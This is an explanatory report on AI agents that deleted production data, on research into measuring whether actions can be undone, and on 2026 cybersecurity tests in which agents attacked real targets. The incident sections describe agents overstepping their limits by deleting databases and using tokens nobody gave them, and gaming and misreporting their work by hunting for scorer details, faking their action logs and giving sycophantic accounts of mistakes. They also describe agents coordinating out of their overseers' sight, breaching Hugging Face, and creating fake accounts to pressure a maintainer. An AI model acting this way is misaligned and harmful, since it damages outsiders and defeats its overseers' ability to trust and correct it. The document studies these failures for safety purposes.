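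The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that in December 2025 AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to look at their cloud costs. Four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Amazon disputes the cause but not the interruption. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, in mainland China, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. An AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took many companies' apps offline, including ChatGPT. It was only slightly longer than the December interruption but did more harm, because more depended on the systems that were down.

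### What came back

Agents kept deleting data in 2026, after all these cases had made the news. *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), a user's post on Google's forum, reports that Antigravity wiped a whole C: drive on 21 July, though nobody has confirmed it. The same month, Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal website. Antipov (2026) explains in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the agent used a tool that empties a scratch database before rebuilding it, and gave it the address of the live one. All 22 tables were lost, and backups saved only part of the data.

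The most lasting loss was a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. An agent deleted it in October 2026, according to a newspaper report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The backup system had failed, so the editors have to cut the season again from the raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them through Dropbox.

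| Case | What the agent deleted | Where it came back from | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | About 2,400 records of people and companies | Replit's rollback | Apparently no data |
| Antigravity | A whole D: drive | The user's other drive | Files he had not copied |
| Kiro | The environment of a cost-reporting service | Not reported | 13 hours of service in one region |
| "terraform destroy" | 2.5 years of course records | A hidden copy at AWS | About a day of service |
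| PocketOS | The live database and its backups | Railway's disaster backup | Most of a weekend's normal business |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 tables of a personal website | Backups and other sources | Some of the data |
| Swedish television | A finished season | Nowhere; raw footage survived | Months of editing |

These cases reached the news, often because the user posted about them, so the table can't show how often deleted data is recovered. It does show that the size of the loss had little to do with the size of the mistake. The agents at PocketOS and on Tassos's computer both deleted the wrong data, and what each user recovered depended on copies that someone had already made for other reasons.

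### What the agents wrote afterwards

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Crane and most of the headlines called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that agents generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that they can be sycophantic. An angry user who asks for an explanation is likely to get an apology, whatever the cause was.

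Records can confirm what the agent later wrote about the command, the token and the file the token came from. But the only evidence that the agent believed the deletion would affect just staging is its own explanation. That explanation is plausible, but it can't show whether the agent was mistaken or would have gone ahead regardless. Nor would the belief explain why the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task.

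The agent also took too much blame in its explanation. It quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, but deleting a volume on Railway isn't a git command. Replit's agent gives an even stronger reason to distrust agents' explanations. It said it had "panicked", which nobody can verify, and in the same conversation it wrongly said that the rollback would not work.

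Reporting damage promptly is still useful. Claude Opus 5 stopped work and told the developer, without being asked, that it had destroyed the database. Whatever produced that message, it let the developer start repairs early.

### Who should have prevented it

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of the model for later. He had paid for what he considered the best model on sale and given it explicit safety rules, so he did not accept that a better model was the answer. He wanted hosts to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, limit what each access token can do, store backups away from the data, and publish how quickly they can recover lost data. He also argued that written instructions to a model are only advice, and the limits have to be built into the systems it acts on.

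Railway accepted part of this. Cooper told Leib the cause was a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and used an old part of the API that lacked the delay. Crane had written that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already restrict a token to one project or one environment, but conceded that the website did not make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. A token restricted to staging should have stopped the deletion, but none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists would have let Crane allow changes to web addresses while forbidding deletions. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was back (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

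Replit took the blame most readily. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and began separating test databases from live ones within days. SaaStr thinks this separation would have prevented the loss entirely, but doubts that Replit's other changes would make an agent respect a code freeze. Google said only that it was investigating. Tassos, who had let Antigravity run commands without his approval, thought responsibility was shared between the user who trusted the tool and the company that built it without guardrails.

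Amazon blamed the user, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that the same thing could have happened with any tool, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. Employees told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work without the approval from a second person that such changes normally need, and that this was the second such outage in a few months. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the other outage had not affected a customer-facing service. It then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier answer.

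The deletion can be both "user error" and "AI error", because Kiro had permission to delete the environment and chose to do so. The 13 April deletion at Railway supports Amazon's position to the extent that people make the same mistake with the same access. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that agents make it more often, but it has not published figures. In March 2026, after further outages, Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reported that an internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

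Amazon's main remedy was mandatory review by a second person. That might well have stopped Kiro, but a reviewer who shares the agent's wrong belief will approve its mistake, as Grigorev's case shows. Grigorev evidently wrote in a reply under his post-mortem that an extra check before the deletion would most likely not have helped. He saw the agent run "terraform destroy" and was fine with it because he didn't know that the state file had changed.

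Grigorev blames himself, not Claude. He has since turned on deletion protection, and every night he exports a backup that does not depend on the database or on Terraform. He has little faith in blocking particular commands, and told Rootly about a post in which an agent, barred from the standard delete command, wrote a short program that did the same thing. He thinks an agent shouldn't be able to reach production at all, and for anything serious he would give it a separate account. He decided this was too much trouble for one person to do for his own site, so he relies on the backups instead.

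## Formal tests of whether an action can be undone

After an agent deleted the PocketOS database, it took most of two days to find out that the data could be recovered. An agent needs to know whether a command can be undone before running it. Researchers have tried to define reversibility precisely enough for a computer to check, first for planning programs and agents in simple simulated worlds, then in 2026 for agents that use software tools.

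### What planning researchers mean by reversible

Automated planning is the branch of AI that looks for a sequence of actions leading from one state of the world to another. Planning researchers care about irreversible actions because these can lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) describes a state as a set of facts that are true. An action can happen only when certain facts are true, and it makes some facts true and others false. An action is reversible if some sequence of later actions, called a *reverse plan*, leads back to exactly the earlier state.

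Whether a reverse plan exists depends on which earlier states are possible. If an agent turns off a light, the reverse plan is to turn it on again. But suppose the action is "make sure the light is on", which works whether the light was on or off before. The result is the same in both cases, so no single reverse plan can restore the earlier state in both. Faber and colleagues would count this action as reversible if the light could only have been off, but not across all states. Saving a new version of a file over an old one has the same problem, because the result doesn't depend on what the old version contained. A backup makes the save reversible by keeping the old version as part of the present state.

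Checking whether an action is reversible can also take a lot of computation. Even if the reverse plan has to be fairly short, deciding whether a single plan can undo the action from every possible state is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

The definition doesn't account for the effort of undoing an action, so a reverse plan with 10,000 steps counts the same as a plan with one. It also doesn't model time, so it can't represent a recovery window. And it covers only the facts that someone has listed. If an agent posts a bank balance in a Slack channel and the only relevant fact listed is "the post is in the channel", deleting the post counts as fully undoing the action. Adding the fact "colleagues know the balance" fixes this, because no later action makes that fact false, but someone has to think of adding it.

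### Relative reachability

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to keep agents that learn by trial and error from doing needless damage while they pursue a reward. For example, an agent carrying a box across a room should avoid breaking a vase on the way, even if no one has listed vases as things to protect. A ban on irreversible actions would be too strict, because some tasks require them, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. They instead subtracted a penalty for side effects from the reward, so that the agent would do something irreversible only if the reward for the task outweighed the penalty.

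The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent can still get back to an earlier state. The trouble is that any irreversible action then costs the maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking 99 more. The relative reachability penalty, d, depends on every state that the agent could have reached and no longer can:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

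The sum runs over all possible states s, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can reach s from x. It is 1 if the agent is already in s, 0 if it can never reach s, and between 0 and 1 if reaching s takes several steps. The baseline is the state used for comparison. Because of the "max", the agent gets no credit for states that have become easier to reach.

Suppose a vase can be on a table, on a shelf or broken. The agent can move or break an intact vase in one step, and nobody can mend a broken one. Each step reduces reachability by a tenth, and the baseline is the vase on the table.

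| How reachable is this state? | From the table (baseline) | From the shelf | From broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the table | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Vase on the shelf | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase broken | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Penalty d | 0 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

Moving the vase makes one state slightly harder to reach, while breaking it makes two states permanently unreachable. The penalty for breaking the vase is 19 times the penalty for moving it.

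When there are several vases, each one the agent breaks increases the penalty, but by less than the one before. If each state counts as either reachable or not, breaking one vase makes two thirds of all states unreachable, however many vases there are. Breaking a second raises this to eight ninths, and after ten, almost all states are unreachable. The penalty therefore differs clearly between one broken vase and three, but hardly at all between ten and a hundred. The formula also counts all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, and think agents could learn which states those are from human feedback.

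### Why the baseline matters

An obvious baseline, the agent's starting state, can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Once the person eats the sushi, many of the original states can no longer be reached, and the agent is penalized even though it did nothing. The agent learned to avoid this penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

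The agent leaves the sushi alone if the baseline is what would have happened had it done nothing from the start. But in another test, the agent was rewarded for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so some versions of the penalty counted the rescued vase as a continuing departure from the baseline. With those versions, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

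The solution was to compare the present with a world in which the agent had skipped only its latest action, and to project both forward to catch delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability did well in both tests and in a third, where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

Doing nothing can cause harm. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so a test that compares its actions with doing nothing would not penalize it for spilling coffee in the car. The exact formula also requires calculating how reachable each state is from every other, which a computer can do for a small grid but not for a company's servers.

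### Learning from the order of events

In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed estimating reversibility from experience by training a neural network to predict which of two shuffled events came first. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. When a glass falls and shatters, the intact glass always comes first. When a ball falls and bounces back up, its high position comes before its low one only about half the time. The method counts a change as irreversible if the network's confidence about the order exceeds a chosen threshold.

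In one test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and a filter rejected any move that counted as irreversible. With a suitable threshold, even an agent that chose moves at random reached the maximum score of 50,000, while standard trained agents typically scored below 3,000. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes but can't pull them, about half the levels need at least one irreversible push, so the agent received a penalty for irreversible moves instead of having them rejected. It solved virtually all the levels. Some moves were hard to recognise as reversible, including a push that took 17 actions to undo.

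*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for judging events within a fixed period, which hides actions that take a long time to reverse, and for using the same threshold everywhere. Another problem is that the order of events shows what usually happens, which may differ from what is possible. If nobody in the data restores a deleted file, deletion looks irreversible even when there is a perfect backup.

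### An agent's beliefs and the state of the world

For agents that use software tools, people can instead write down in advance what each tool does and what would undo it, because the tools have names and documentation.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, a paper from April 2026, separate an agent's beliefs from the state of the world. For an agent built on a language model, the beliefs are text, and software can always cut the text off at an earlier point. An email that the agent sent in the meantime stays sent. They sort actions into four classes by what they do to the world:

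- *Idempotent* actions, as the paper uses the word, change nothing, such as reading a file.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which the agent can delete again.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. The agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation at a reasonable cost, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

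The further action in the third class is a *compensating action*. The idea comes from sagas, a 1987 database technique for long jobs made up of many steps. If a late step fails, the database runs a compensating step for each earlier one, rather than treating it as if it had never happened.

Zhai and colleagues tested what an agent should do when the user's wishes change halfway through a task. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the agent planned an event, arranged a trip or published a report using simulated tools. The user changed the request just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action. One method went back to just before the earliest action that conflicted with the new request, compensated for that action and carried on. Another undid everything and started again. The results scored 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, too close to tell apart, but the first method discarded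 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for the second.

An agent that knew about the user's change from the beginning scored 3.79. The first method came within 0.19 of that score when all the tools were exactly reversible, and fell short by 0.44 to 0.77 when some were not. This supports the paper's thesis that an agent's flexibility is limited by how reversible its actions are, though the thesis more or less follows from the definitions. The method also needs a capable model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 it scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the user's change, which scored 2.08. The researchers built and labelled the tools themselves, so the experiment shows how to use correct labels but doesn't show how to get them.

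Most real systems are far from this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that few could undo anything, and that the rarest ability was undoing effects outside the agent, such as payments and deletions. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that when a user rolls back an agent's work, the software should mark the steps it cannot undo, to prevent a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". Agents may need the same warning, because experiments have found that an undo option makes some of them act more.

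### POLAR's search for an inverse

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, presented a program in October that looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. For each tool, a person writes down what would reverse it and how confident they are, on a scale up to 1. POLAR then gives the proposed action a score:

- An action with an exact inverse gets the person's confidence as its score.
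- So does an action that is reversible only under some condition, if the condition holds at the time. Otherwise it gets 0.
- For an action that someone can only compensate, POLAR multiplies the confidence by one minus the loss.
- An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, gets 0.

When several steps are involved, POLAR uses the lowest score, and it blocks anything that scores below 0.80. Suppose an agent wants to change a flight, and changing it back would cost a fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and POLAR allows the change. With a loss of 0.2, the score falls to 0.76 and POLAR blocks it.

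Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They used six fairly small models, with 150 runs for each model in each business. POLAR raised the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the airline, it raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered those of the two stronger ones. In the shop, it lowered the scores of five of the six models, and gpt-oss-120B's fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had often blocked returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but customers had probably asked for.

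Even the gains on the airline tasks may have little to do with reversibility. In one test, POLAR accepted only exact inverses. No airline tool has one, so POLAR refused nearly every change to a booking. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full rules, presumably because many of the tasks call for a refusal anyway. The benchmark measures whether the agent completes its task, so it can't show whether POLAR prevented any harm.

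### Declared reversibility classes

In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi give every tool a class in advance. A small program then looks up the class, adjusts it for the details of the command, and decides whether the agent has to ask.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone |
| R1 | Restoring the exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
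| R2 | Compensation at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone |

An action qualifies for R1 only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the person or organization the agent acts for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion met the first condition but not the second, because only the hosting company could reach the surviving copy.

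Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of these, 333 change nothing and 115, or 21%, are irreversible. In Anthropic's data, 0.8% of tool calls seemed irreversible. The two percentages are compatible because the first is a share of tools and the second is a share of calls, and because a tool's basic label reflects its broadest effect.

They then applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. In 29 runs they could match a successful attack to a particular action. Asking a person to approve every change would have caught 18 of those actions, while the classes, with an extra rule about leaks, would have caught all 29. The other 11 were caught by treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the classes required only nine more approval requests, 1,904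 instead of 1,895. This was also a replay, so nobody knows whether a person would have refused the requests.

The experiments on undoing actions are perhaps more useful. In one, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited another paragraph, and the experimenters restored the agent's backup. This removed both edits. In another, deleting a table the agent had created returned the database to its original state, but also erased a row someone had added since. As in the sushi example, the starting state is the wrong thing to restore once other people have made changes. Merging the versions of the file removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

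### Four actions under the three schemes

The three papers do not classify all of the following actions themselves, so some of the entries apply their definitions to new cases.

| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | Reversible | Exact inverse, score near 1 | R1, if no outsider has seen the edit |
| Deleting a live volume with a 48-hour delay | Reversible for 48 hours, then irreversible | Reversible under a condition, score near 1 | R3, because a service goes down |
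| Emailing a customer | Compensable, by sending a correction | Outside effect, score 0 | R4 |
| Publishing a secret | Irreversible | Outside effect, score 0 | R4 |

All three treat the file as safe. They differ on the email. Zhai and colleagues ask whether a correction would make the situation acceptable, while the other two don't count a correction as a remedy once a message has gone out. Either can be right, since a correction repairs a wrong meeting time quite well but does little for an insult. Whether leaking the secret can be remedied depends largely on what the secret is. The owner of a leaked password can change it, which may limit the loss if nobody has used it yet, but a patient can't change a leaked diagnosis.

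The volume example shows a weakness in the scores. POLAR checks its conditions when the agent acts, which is always the start of the 48 hours. So the deletion gets the same high score on a Monday morning as just before a long weekend, when the owner may notice too late.

### Wrong labels

All of these schemes depend on someone describing the tools correctly. To check the labels, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, only 75 matched the original label, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Agreement was lowest for R1, the label that matters most because it lets the agent act alone. Sufi agreed with one of the 31 R1 labels and moved the other 30 tools into classes where the agent has to ask.

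This suggests that two people could apply the same definitions to the same tool and give an agent quite different amounts of freedom. It is not an error rate, because some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could repair it.

Waghmare and Sufi reply that people can at least test a written label. In their own experiments, they found that they had wrongly labeled saving changes in git, the version control program, as R1. When the change was part of an unfinished merge, the standard undo command lost the record of the merge. They also treat any unknown tool as R4 unless a trusted description indicates otherwise, which protects against missing labels but not overly lenient ones. Kang and colleagues admit a similar gap in POLAR, which can approve an irreversible action if the person describing the tool listed a way to undo it but forgot the side effect.

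### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

If an agent deletes a file and then its backup, each deletion can look reversible on its own, even though the two together are not. POLAR scores a sequence by its lowest-scoring step, which catches a sequence that contains one irreversible step but misses the two deletions if each scores well.

The planning definition can handle this problem because it makes reversibility depend on the state in which the action happens. Deleting the backup is reversible only while the original exists. A checker therefore has to assess the second deletion after the first has happened, and can't rely on a fixed label for "delete". POLAR updates its picture of the system at every turn, but that picture includes only what somebody thought to describe.

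Waghmare and Sufi cover one important case with the extra rule about leaks that they used in their replay. Reading a private file and opening a web page each change nothing, but an agent can send the file's contents to a stranger by putting them in the page's address. Once an agent has read any data, the rule raises every action that could carry data out to R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Nobody has a comparable rule for every harmful combination of actions, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one.

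### What reversibility leaves out

Sending a meeting reminder and leaking medical records are both R4, because nobody can make the recipients forget what they read. If an agent has to ask before every R4 action, the user gets the same kind of request for both, and someone who has approved fifty reminders may approve the leak without reading the request.

The researchers accept that their schemes leave out severity. Waghmare and Sufi write that even a compensable action can do serious harm, and that their classes don't replace a judgement of severity. Kang and colleagues say that their score measures how recoverable an action is, not whether it is safe or authorised by the user. In the earlier formula, reversibility affects c, the chance that someone stops or undoes a mistake in time, while severity is part of S, the loss if nobody does. An agent needs to estimate both to decide when to ask,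 and safety engineers have long had scales for severity.

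## Tests in 2026 that reached real people and systems

To judge how severe or reversible an agent's action is, people have to know what it will affect. In July 2026, the people running two cybersecurity tests, one at OpenAI and one at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), were wrong about what their agents would affect. Such tests measure how well AI models can break into computer systems, and testers often switch off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with an attack. That is reasonable as long as the agents attack only practice targets. In both tests, the agents went on to attack people and companies that had nothing to do with the exercise.

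### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI started a series of experiments with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to get a "flag", data that proves it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Each had its own sandbox, an environment that should seal it off from other systems. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw did not offer a way in.

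METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. METR evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them. Its small team spent six days at OpenAI and found that agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, had discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents joined in, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

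Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked, so they could fool it.

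As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that second check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The attack seems to have required both a wrong goal, getting a passing score by any means, and a wrong belief about the scorer. With the same goal and better information, the agents would probably have cheated on their own test without attacking Hugging Face.

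METR reports that agents joined the attack because they expected it to help everyone on the board, even though they realised it was unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly took part.

On 10 July, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face on the internet and posted them. The next morning it found a way to get at data it should not have seen, and once a second agent had confirmed the method, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. Because a single discovery changed the behaviour of most of the group within hours, the incident is more like the fault at Knight Capital than 700 independent mistakes of the kind assumed in the simple model of expected harm.

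METR's figures are estimates. The records were so long that the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, but METR says the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it.

### What Hugging Face lost

METR had agreed with OpenAI not to assess the extent of the break-in, so the details of the damage come mainly from the two companies. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) summarises what they disclosed. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents got into five customer datasets that appeared to be related to benchmarks, one database, internal login details, groups of servers and some of the company's source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it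 had released. As Dubach points out, this doesn't show that the agents couldn't make changes, or that they saw nothing else.

The incident affected others besides Hugging Face. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the agents also used exposed login details to get into four accounts on four public services. They routed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read from the other two. According to a July 2026 Fortune article, they launched the main attack from a server environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left unsecured.

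The harm was real but fairly modest. Hugging Face could replace its login details and check its servers, though this would take some staff time. Nobody can undo the agents' reading of customers' data, but the data seem to have been about benchmarks, not people. At least part of the loss was therefore irreversible but minor, as with Shane Mac's bank balance.

The harm could have been much greater. Other people build on what they download from Hugging Face, so a hidden change to a popular model could have spread widely. An August article in Fortune (2026) raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or a hospital.

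The agents' narrow aim probably greatly limited the damage. They were looking for information about a scorer, and they focused less on Hugging Face after finding little of use there. Many of their runs also ended around the start of 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators METR identified, and METR does not know why. Neither the narrow aim nor the end of the runs was a safeguard. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

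OpenAI, the company responsible, did not learn of the breach until a week afterwards, according to Fortune. Hugging Face, the victim, had already ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. In the earlier formula, OpenAI's own monitoring added almost nothing to c, the chance of stopping or undoing a mistake in time.

Even a good monitor might have had trouble with the records, because many agents looked for ways to falsify the logs of their own actions. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. These were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, not at human investigators. But METR can't rule out that it missed larger fakes, since good ones are hard to spot.

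In its technical report, OpenAI describes the test environment as secure and says the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package store. It also reports that agents had used the store to communicate earlier, in May, and that they compromised it and caused an outage in early July.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The outage gives that claim some support because agents had already broken through one boundary, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have expected them to attack another company. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot".

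In *AI #195* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of 19 July, when five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved OpenAI's private grading code, roughly what the agents at Hugging Face had been looking for earlier.

### A software maintainer and a set of fake accounts

UK AISI ran its test later the same month. Agents had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, and UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* stresses that the agents therefore did not escape from anything.

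In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake accounts to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run malicious code.

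The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. The behaviour started on 25 July. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within an hour.

UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts this slightly more strongly, saying the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both descriptions seem fair. The maintainer had to deal with a deceptive campaign, and GitHub, which hosted the project, had to help remove what the agent left behind. These losses were small, but if the maintainer had approved the code, anyone who installed the next version could have been running it. UK AISI says the margin between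 failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

The test's instructions were partly to blame. In some runs, an error in them led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. UK AISI also had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. But in other runs, Mythos 5 had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went outside it.

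### Telling the agent that its target is real

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, telling it that the people were real should have stopped the attack. UK AISI tried this in simulation and announced the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

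The experiment used compaction, the process that lost Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent. The researchers took the summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. Then they let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the responses to its actions. In separate runs, they asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

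After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its attack rate did not change. It still attacked in every run with all 16 additions.

An explicit instruction prevented attacks much more effectively than information did. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is still a poor result for an explicit prohibition, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The rate may be lower in ordinary use, because users normally give such orders directly rather than in a summary of earlier work.

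The edited summaries still contained older statements that conflicted with the new ones, which might have confused the agent. But Mythos 5 resolved the conflict correctly when asked a question, and failed only while working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, although they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

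The researchers also found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, which they call "motivated reasoning". For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 gave more of these reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

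This makes the division between wrong goals and wrong beliefs less clear. An agent that wants to finish its task may adopt whatever belief lets it do so, and correcting that belief then does little good. This tendency also makes the agent harder to supervise. In separate incidents that Anthropic has disclosed, the company itself gave Claude a false belief. It told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues report that in the incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's written reasoning made the attack look justified.

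Mythos 5 was the worst case, but five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. For most of them, this gap between answers and actions depended on the exact question. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An agent can hardly take more care at high stakes if it never considers what the stakes are. Other researchers have tested more directly whether agents respond to the stakes, by varying the consequences of an agent's mistake.

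### Why testers accepted the risk

Testers can tolerate an agent that attacks everything it finds if it can reach only practice targets. Cybersecurity tests therefore combine conditions that would be reckless elsewhere. Testers run many agents, give them skills and permission to attack, switch off filters and may not watch them closely. In the formula, N and p are high and c is low, so only a small S keeps the expected harm down. If an agent escapes the test environment, or someone has left it with access to outside systems, S becomes the value of whatever it finds there.

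Suppose a tester runs 10,000 agents and a fifth of them try to act on the outside world, which is about the rate for Mythos 5 in UK AISI's test. If the sandbox stops 99.9% of the attempts, two agents still get out. That is a fairly good sandbox, but the agent in the opening example made only ten mistakes in 10,000 actions without one. The calculation also assumes that each agent has to find its own way out, whereas OpenAI's agents told one another how to get out.

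UK AISI's mistake was different, because it knew the agents had internet access. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. An internet connection that a weak agent uses only to download tools lets a stronger one create identities and pressure strangers, so the stakes rose even though the setting stayed the same.

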